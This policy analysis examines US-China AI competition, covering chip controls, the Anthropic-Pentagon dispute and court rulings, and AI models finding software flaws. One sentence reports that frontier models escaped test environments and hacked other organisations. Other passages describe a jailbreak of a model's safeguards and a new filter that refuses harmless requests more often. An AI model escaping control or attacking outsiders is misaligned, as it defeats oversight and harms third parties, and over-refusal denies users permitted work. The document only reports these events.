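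Congress subsidised chip factories in 2022, but civilian spending on AI research never came near the $32 billion the commission proposed. Its ideas about restricting China had more success, partly because people who held them took jobs in the White House. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, joined Biden's staff in 2021 to work on technology and national security. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2021) warned the commission's summit that July about rivals who use their dominance of critical supply chains coercively.

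In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan went further than the commission had (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He replaced the old aim of staying a couple of generations ahead with that of keeping "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* treats this new aim as the start of the policy that followed. Because the aim sets no point at which the lead is large enough, there is always a reason for another restriction.

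Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) presents the Biden administration's chip controls as a result of its drive to stay ahead of China, and the order of events supports this. It sums up what senior officials had said privately about that goal as "nothing else matters". Those words paraphrase unnamed people and overstate the case, because the same administration also made labs report safety tests.

### Chips for China

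Three weeks after Sullivan's speech, on October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department stopped Nvidia and its competitor AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) calls the controls a landmark in US-China relations. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just under the limits, and a year later the department banned those as well. Officials kept tightening the rules until January 2025, with support from both parties in Congress, according to The Wire China (2025).

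Biden's last addition, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, set up a worldwide licensing system to stop China from getting American chips through third countries. Officials told Axios (2025) that they wanted to keep AI from helping Beijing's military development. The rule would also have made it harder for American companies to build data centres abroad. Trump's Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

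Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed several times. His administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then allowed its sale that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. After a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved customers. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications one by one in January 2026, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in Ya Libnan. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says the chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, pressed his staff to approve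 sales faster.

Beijing was a second obstacle. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August 2026. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25 and then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason in November, though the US government had issued new export rules the day before she spoke. The company's forecast for the next quarter includes no such sales, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

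When factories cannot meet demand, restricting chip sales to Chinese buyers leaves more chips for American labs, which helps them build faster. But it also weakens their competitors, which gives them less reason to hurry. The supply effect looks small, because the $2.4 billion is about a quarter of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in its third quarter, and the H200 belongs to an older generation that American labs want less. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls the controls a major contributor to America's lead. If he is right, they have given American labs more time.

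Washington has also considered keeping Chinese models out of the American market. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes a renewed push for a ban in July, after the release of Kimi, a strong and cheap model. American companies were switching to Chinese models to save money. A ban would send some of them back to OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have more revenue to spend on compute and less pressure to lower their prices.

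### Who wanted the controls

Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and Nvidia has fought them, as each company's business would predict. Lisa Su, who runs AMD, took a position in between. *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (Axios, 2025) reports that she told an Axios event that the most advanced chips should stay under control but that spreading American technology abroad was also good. Her position largely fits her company's business too, since AMD sells chips.

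People with no chips or models to sell have taken both sides on chip exports to China. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, as saying that in the race "the metric is market share". By that measure a chip sold to China counts as a gain for the US, which is close to what Jensen Huang argued when he ran Nvidia. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, supports keeping AI technology from the Chinese military but calls the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Biden's officials, by contrast, wanted strict controls before most of them had any connection with a lab. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology and national security policy in Biden's White House, later became head of national security policy at Anthropic,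 as ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* notes. His career could show that Anthropic's view is sincere or that the company hires people who already agree with it, and both are probably true.

Nvidia's timing is more revealing. Phenomenal World points out that when the White House asked for comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company proposed giving China access to leading American chips. Within months Huang was publicly lobbying for sales to China. Nvidia had wanted access to the Chinese market just as much in March, but officials had since become more willing to listen. Huang may have believed all along that the controls were bad for America, and he told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country". But if Nvidia waited for a good moment to say so, it was at least choosing for tactical reasons when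 to tell the public its view of the national interest.

Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which also trains some of its models on Nvidia's chips. Amodei kept attacking Nvidia's sales to China afterwards. He risked annoying an investor and supplier, though the risk was modest because many others want to do business with Anthropic. That makes the company somewhat more likely to be sincere than its policy position alone would suggest.

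The dispute also shows that the goal of beating China can lead to opposite policies. In pursuing it, the Biden administration banned sales of the chips to China and the Trump administration allowed them, and both could say they were protecting America's lead.

### Cheaper building and fewer rules

In a national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden told agencies to adopt frontier models, speed up visas for AI specialists, help with power for data centres and protect the labs from foreign spies. He also made a government institute, the forerunner of CAISI, the labs' main contact for voluntary safety tests. The memorandum provided no large sum of money. The Pentagon's contracts with four labs came nine months later, under his successor.

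Trump had by then cancelled Biden's main executive order on AI, which required labs to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. The law professor Aram Gavoor, a guest on Lawfare (2025), described the change as a return to where Trump had left AI policy in 2021. Reporting a training run takes staff time but doesn't delay the run, so the repeal probably saved the labs very little.

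The AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, proposes more than 90 actions. Most would help the companies by cutting regulation, speeding up permits, expanding the power supply and promoting American AI abroad. Others would tighten chip controls or have CAISI test models for dangers to national security. On the day the plan was released, Trump also signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, with exemptions from environmental review where the law allows.

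He also wanted data centres on federal land, as Biden had. The Energy Department chose four sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. When it first invited proposals, the department hoped to have data centres running on its land by the end of 2027. No lab has trained a model there yet, unless the builders were far ahead of schedule.

Attempts to override state AI laws have mostly failed in Congress. Senator Ted Cruz argued that beating China had to come before regulating AI safety, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court instead. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In June 2026 members of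 both parties circulated a draft bill that would temporarily suspend some state AI laws, while states kept passing new ones.

Even overriding every state AI law would not save a frontier lab much time. The frontier model laws that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois mainly require companies to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. A lab needs lawyers and engineers to comply, but it can train its next model in the meantime. Overriding the states would matter more if one of them were about to pass a much stricter law, such as one requiring a licence to train models.

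### When Washington held the companies back

The administration's attitude to new models changed after April 2026, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in software and restricted its release. Officials drafted an order that would let labs show the government their most powerful models before releasing them to the public. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 with technology executives present, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand.

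Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want "to get in the way of that lead". *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the decision to a call that morning from David Sacks, who reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into licensing and let China get ahead. Zuckerberg and Musk also spoke to Trump in the last hours before the decision, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, he wanted to do this anyway, and China gave him an acceptable justification. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that the draft order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing, so it is hard to see how it threatened America's lead.

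Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. The draft set a 90-day review window, and the final version allows up to 30 days. If the warnings about China caused that change, they saved a participating lab as much as 60 days on each major release. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order required the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a secret test of cyber capabilities and decide which models were strong enough to cover.

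The government's harshest step came ten days after the signing, outside this voluntary process. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations for defensive work. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either version, an official confirmed to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The ban covered some of the people who built Mythos. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

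Researchers at Amazon had set this off by finding a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Amazon also competes with Anthropic, and one analyst says in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) that Amazon would often see Anthropic as an enemy. Anthropic says that much weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in its own tests. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the behaviour normal for any model that can write secure code. If they were right, the government had cut foreigners off from a capability that a Chinese lab already offered them.

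Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that Commerce used its power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The department often uses this power for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used it so broadly. Only a year earlier, it had promised to rescind the diffusion rule because the rule would stifle innovation. Some observers suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon.

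Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important models and significant computing time for tests. It also asked for binding rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

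Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so the model lost about a tenth of its highest-earning period. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that this could happen again, Business Standard reports. The delay had little to do with China in particular, because the order applied equally to a British bank, a Canadian researcher in California and anyone in Beijing.

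On August 4, officials met the leading labs to present the finished process for voluntary reviews of new AI models. The administration had earlier taken a hands-off approach to AI to avoid losing the race with China, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Reviewers check whether a new model could help someone make biological weapons, break into classified systems or disrupt the networks that control nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Both companies nevertheless complained of inconsistent reviews, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had still not published the rules in September.

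The process exempts open models, including many of the Chinese ones. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that an executive said this made no sense, since open models can be just as dangerous. The exemption also means that a policy that officials justify on national security grounds applies to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but not to some of their Chinese competitors.

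### How much would have been built anyway

Alphabet and Meta would probably have done most of their capital spending without the Action Plan. Alphabet spent about $52 billion on capital projects in 2024 and announced in February 2025 that it would spend about $75 billion that year. Meta spent $39 billion in 2024 and planned to spend at least $60 billion in 2025. Both companies made these plans five months before the Action Plan. They have since raised their budgets much further, but by then many more customers were paying for AI, which could explain the increases without the plan.

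Private investors were to fund Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project. Builders broke ground at its first site, in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024, when Biden was president and the Action Plan was more than a year away. Stargate is often cited as a product of government policy because Trump announced it at the White House the day after his inauguration.

Waiting for permits and power can delay a data centre by years, so policy that shortens the wait could save a lot of time. Full federal environmental reviews completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. But a data centre on private land usually doesn't need one, because no federal agency has to approve it. Power is the more common obstacle. A typical American power plant completed in 2023 began commercial operation nearly five years after requesting a grid connection. Labs have found ways around the wait.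 In 2024 xAI opened its first large data centre in Memphis after 122 days of work, partly by running gas turbines next to the building. It got a local permit for the turbines the following year.

Faster permitting speeds up a project only when permits are what is delaying it. Suppose a site needs 12 months for permits, 18 for construction and 36 for a grid connection, and all three can proceed at once. Abolishing the permits would not change the opening date. Using on-site turbines instead of waiting for the grid would let the site open 18 months earlier, as soon as construction finished. Federal orders can shorten the grid wait at some sites, and there the competition with China, by prompting those orders, may have saved a company a year or more. The orders help much less when a county board refuses to rezone the land.

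Rules that never took effect may matter more than any help the government gave AI companies. More than 1,300 AI workers have called for slower development, and people inside the administration have answered, "What about China?" Without that argument, Congress might by now have passed something like the law Amodei proposes, under which outside testers would examine the strongest models and the government could block a dangerous one. But Congress usually doesn't pass technology bills, so it might have passed nothing anyway.

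Even a strict law of this kind would delay releases more than research. If every model had to wait 90 days before release, the lab could still use it internally from the first day to help build the next. The wait would slow the race to AGI mainly through lost revenue, unless the law also covered internal use.

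## What happened when company limits met military demands

When a lab's rules forbid something the military wants, the lab has to give up either the rule or the business. Its choice is better evidence of its aims than what its executives tell the Senate. From 2018 to 2025, the companies mostly shifted toward giving up the rules. Anthropic also dropped most of its rules, but in February 2026 it refused to allow two uses of Claude, and the government tried to bar it from all federal work.

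### How the companies loosened their rules

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to find people and vehicles in drone footage with image recognition software, some of which Google supplied. When the press revealed Google's part in March 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

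Google gave up little revenue by leaving. Press reports put the contract at about $9 million. Executives hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year, but the company's total revenue in 2018 was about $137 billion. It had more to lose if engineers quit. Rivalry with China doesn't seem to have influenced the decision much either, since Google was secretly developing a censored search engine for Chinese users that same year.

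OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 without announcing it. When reporters noticed, the company said that it wanted simpler rules and that the ban had seemed to exclude work it approved of, such as cybersecurity tools it was developing with a Pentagon research agency. The company still prohibited using its models to develop weapons or harm people. The old rule was also awkward because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was already selling OpenAI's models to government agencies.

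Companies cited China more often that autumn as a reason to work with the military. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors, arguing that the United States needed American open models to compete with Chinese ones. Days earlier, the press had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version of Llama. Meta gave the models away, so it stood to gain goodwill in Washington more than sales. Anthropic's deal with Palantir and Amazon followed the same week. In December OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril on defences against drones, and the two companies presented this as part of the race with China. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and needed large customers.

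Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. It explained the change in a post by Hassabis and Manyika, who wrote that democracies should lead in AI. At the time, Google was competing with Amazon and Microsoft for government cloud contracts.

Strategic competition explains only part of this shift. Beijing had published its plan to lead the world in AI a year before Google left Maven. By 2025 the companies had models that could help with almost any office or intelligence task, and each knew that if it refused to sell them to the military, a competitor would. Staff also had less power to object. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 workers after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine was a strategic cause, because it had made military work more respectable in Silicon Valley.

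### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, in June 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, uses both sides' emails and declarations to reconstruct what happened next. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. Anthropic's rules for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

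In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, extending the requirement to other suppliers.

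Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable. He wrote that such weapons may prove critical to national defence, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help make them more reliable.

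The Pentagon held that the government decides how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier has no say in it. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the military. As an example, Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later recalled Anthropic's leaders telling him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably see it as asking a company for permission.

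Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Amodei told the Pentagon before it acted that the company did not object to that use, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

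The Pentagon had reason to object to the limits, since no army wants a supplier that can stop a mission, and it would be strange for a private company to settle questions of surveillance law by contract. The company also had a reasonable case, because suppliers often restrict how customers use their products, and the Pentagon had worked under these limits since 2024 without treating them as a danger.

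Hegseth ended the meeting by threatening to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27. He said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He refused the demand on February 26.

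### The order and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that was trying to dictate how the military fights. Hegseth posted soon afterwards that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it.

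Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have applied to Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which supply both the military and Anthropic. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic disputes that he had this power and argues that the law covers only contractors' work for the Pentagon. The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower than his post. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told the department's offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

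Trump and Hegseth wrote about who commands the military and about the lives of American troops, and did not mention China in either post. Amodei did use the language of strategic competition. He opened his refusal by affirming the importance of defeating "our autocratic adversaries", and pointed to the revenue Anthropic had given up by cutting off Chinese-linked customers. The day after the ban, Fortune (2026) reported that he had told CBS News the country must defend itself against China and Russia.

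The Pentagon's actions suggest that it cared more about control over its suppliers than about keeping one particular model. It expelled an Anthropic model that its own secretary admired while American forces were carrying out active operations, which was odd timing if its first priority was to have the best AI available against China. Officials could reply that a model whose maker may object is itself a military weakness, and that other labs were ready to take Anthropic's place.

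They had not quite given up on Anthropic either. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The terms its rivals accepted

Common Dreams reported before the deadline that Musk's xAI had already signed an agreement with the Pentagon and that Google was close to one. According to Fortune (2026), more than 100 Google workers wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for limits like Anthropic's. A much larger protest in 2018 had ended Google's role in Maven, but this time Google signed an agreement allowing its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose".

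OpenAI reached its own agreement on the day of Trump's order. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract permits "all lawful purposes" but protects three red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI relies less on written restrictions than Anthropic did. It runs the models on cloud servers with its own safety filters, and OpenAI employees with security clearances work alongside the military. OpenAI argues that this makes its limits easier to enforce than those in Anthropic's original contract.

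The written limit on weapons depends heavily on government policy. It forbids the military to let the model direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon writes that policy. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to today's rules, so loosening them later would not change the limit. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need to run the model on board, which the contract rules out. A drone that must keep working when the enemy jams its signals probably would need that, but a weapon with a dependable data link could in principle take instructions from a remote server.

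OpenAI got more on surveillance. On March 2 it announced extra wording that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including through personal data the government buys. This addressed nearly the same gap in the law that Amodei had complained about. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement. Within days of expelling Anthropic, the Pentagon had given a competitor much of what Anthropic wanted, in writing, on one of the two disputed uses.

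The difference may lie in who sets the limits. OpenAI's terms are tied to existing law, and the Pentagon had told OpenAI that it already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. Anthropic wanted its limits to apply even to uses the law allowed. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, but he was right that words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for argument about data the military collects by accident.

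OpenAI said it signed because the military needed strong AI as potential adversaries adopted it, and because it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the labs. It opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the government to offer every lab the same terms. Signing also gave OpenAI a position that Anthropic had just lost. A contract capped at $200 million can't have been the main attraction for a company of OpenAI's size, but the prospect of larger contracts might have been, as might the wish to avoid being treated as Anthropic was.

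The Pentagon also wanted the model itself to be more compliant. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, quotes a clause calling for "minimal refusal rates" from documents released to The Intercept. The clause concerned how OpenAI trained or configured the model, regardless of the written limits on use. OpenAI says it rejected this wording in an early draft and the Pentagon agreed to remove it.

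It remains unclear whether that is right. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the outlet contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to check. If OpenAI's account is correct, a lab refused one of the Pentagon's demands in private and suffered nothing for it, which suggests that Anthropic provoked officials partly by refusing in public.

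### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk.

| | 2010 law on military systems | 2018 law on federal supply chains |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
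| First ruling | Blocked on March 26 | Left in force on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Upheld 2–1, September 25 |

Lin's March order also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's post while the case continued. It did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The government then removed the labels and took steps to let federal employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS.

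On April 8, 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, three D.C. Circuit judges declined to suspend the other designation. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they thought it would be worse for judges to decide how the military obtains AI during a conflict than for one company to face a limited financial risk.

By August, Anthropic had largely rebutted the government's technical case. The government's only detailed justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, that an installed model doesn't change by itself, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The government did not dispute this evidence, but argued that Anthropic might hide a change in a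 future model and said it no longer trusted the company not to do so.

Lin replied that anyone could have this worry about any opaque AI system, and that Anthropic stood out because it had criticized the government. Michael himself had written that the risk grew when the company began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand.

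The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in silence. Its lawyers pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials punished the company only after it rejected the contract term. They added that officials would not have kept negotiating if the dispute were about speech. Lin thought the continued talks counted against the government, because officials who feared sabotage by Anthropic would not have been close to a deal with it.

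A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the 2018 law was still in force, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it on September 25.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using an old version forever. The majority found this enough for the company to count as someone who might "manipulate" the product. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

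Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby verbs in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate deception. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower 2010 law. The rulings differ on whether Anthropic's speech caused its punishment. Lin's explanation fits the February posts better, since a disagreement over a contract term hardly requires a boycott by every company that does business with the military. The appeals court's explanation is more plausible for the narrower exclusion, because a buyer who insists on a term will usually drop a seller who refuses it.

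On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

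### What the refusal cost

Anthropic may have gained from saying no. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit quoted Amodei telling staff that the public saw them "as the heroes" and that Claude had reached second place in the app store. The judges also cited an article suggesting that the $200 million Anthropic gave up might be the best marketing money in Silicon Valley. On this reading, the company traded a contract worth well under 1% of its revenue for publicity and a more loyal staff.

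Things did turn out that way, but Amodei could not have counted on it when he refused. Hegseth had threatened much more than the contract. Investors had just valued Anthropic at about $380 billion. Even a 1% chance that the government would destroy the company by cutting it off from its chip and cloud suppliers was therefore an expected loss of $3.8 billion, or 19 times the contract's ceiling. Anthropic's lawyers presumably thought such a ban would fail in court, and they were right, but they couldn't be sure how long that would take or what customers would do in the meantime.

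Before the March injunction, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing half or more of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. It grew rapidly later in the year, but this is weaker evidence that it could withstand the ban than it seems, because Lin's injunction was blocking the broadest measures for most of that time.

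The refusal therefore supports the view that founders' beliefs matter. Amodei distrusts any government with unchecked power, including a democratic one, and the limit on surveillance follows from that distrust. Someone who feared only China would have had little reason to keep it. The commercial view can also explain the refusal, if Anthropic expected to lose more researchers and customers by giving in than by refusing. It explains the public fight less well, since a company interested only in its reputation could have sought a quiet compromise like OpenAI's.

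Anthropic still treats the dispute as a danger to its business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors the dispute could seriously damage its reputation however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. She also reports that the prospectus lists possible nationalisation, a government takeover of the company, among its political risks. Prospectuses list many risks that never happen, but Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act makes nationalisation less far-fetched for Anthropic than for most software companies.

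The military kept its access to frontier AI throughout. Other labs took on the classified work, and part of the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, was deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model while the department still officially considered the company a supply-chain risk. The 180-day phase-out doesn't explain this deployment, because Mythos was a new model and not one the agency was already using.

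The episode may have a larger effect on other labs. In April a contracting industry source told Nextgov/FCW that contractors feared the administration would disqualify them for past decisions or public statements, even if they had done good work, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, while their employers kept their agreements with the Pentagon. A lab that wants to refuse a military use now has to consider its other federal business and its contractor customers as well as the contract in question, and together these are worth more to it than the $200 million.

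## Whether a lead in AI models brings military advantage

The NSA kept using Anthropic's newest model while the rest of the Pentagon was trying to remove the company's products, presumably because the model did something the agency needed. But the strategic argument for companies to race holds only if better models make their country much stronger in war.

Amodei has written that a Chinese lead in AI would put projects linked to the Communist Party in a position to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that this leaves out most of the steps between a lead and dominance. He argues that a lead matters only if it gives one side a specific capability that works outside the laboratory, that the other side can't counter, and that outlasts the next model release. A lead could provide such a capability by helping a country find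 flaws in software, analyse intelligence, plan and choose targets faster, run autonomous weapons or speed up weapons research. The evidence is much better for finding software flaws than for the other uses.

### Flaws in software

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it would not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and it had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

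Those are a company's figures about its own product, but Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides a check because it had to fix the bugs. Schneier (2026) quotes Mozilla in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* as saying that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes, while Mythos led to 271. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Mythos bugs as highly severe. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 423 security fixes from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. The jump from 22 to 271 probably overstates the difference between the two models, because Mozilla had also built better software for directing them in the meantime.

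An enemy could not necessarily have used each of the 271 bugs that Mythos found to break into Firefox. Mozilla explains that attackers usually have to combine several bugs, and that its engineers generally don't build working attacks to see whether a bug is usable. Firefox's older defences also stopped many of the models' attempts. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. The advantage of Mythos is speed and quantity, which is still very useful to an intelligence agency that can't hire enough elite researchers. The article also says that the British government's AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos can carry out multi-stage attacks on a network by itself.

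The NSA is interested in Mythos for both defence and attack. ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, says the agency has been testing Mythos on American military networks and searching for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In August officials were still trying to find out whether the model could get into the best protected foreign networks, so its value for attack was unproven even to the people with the best access to it. A senior official who had recently left the government nevertheless compared giving up the model to "unilateral disarmament".

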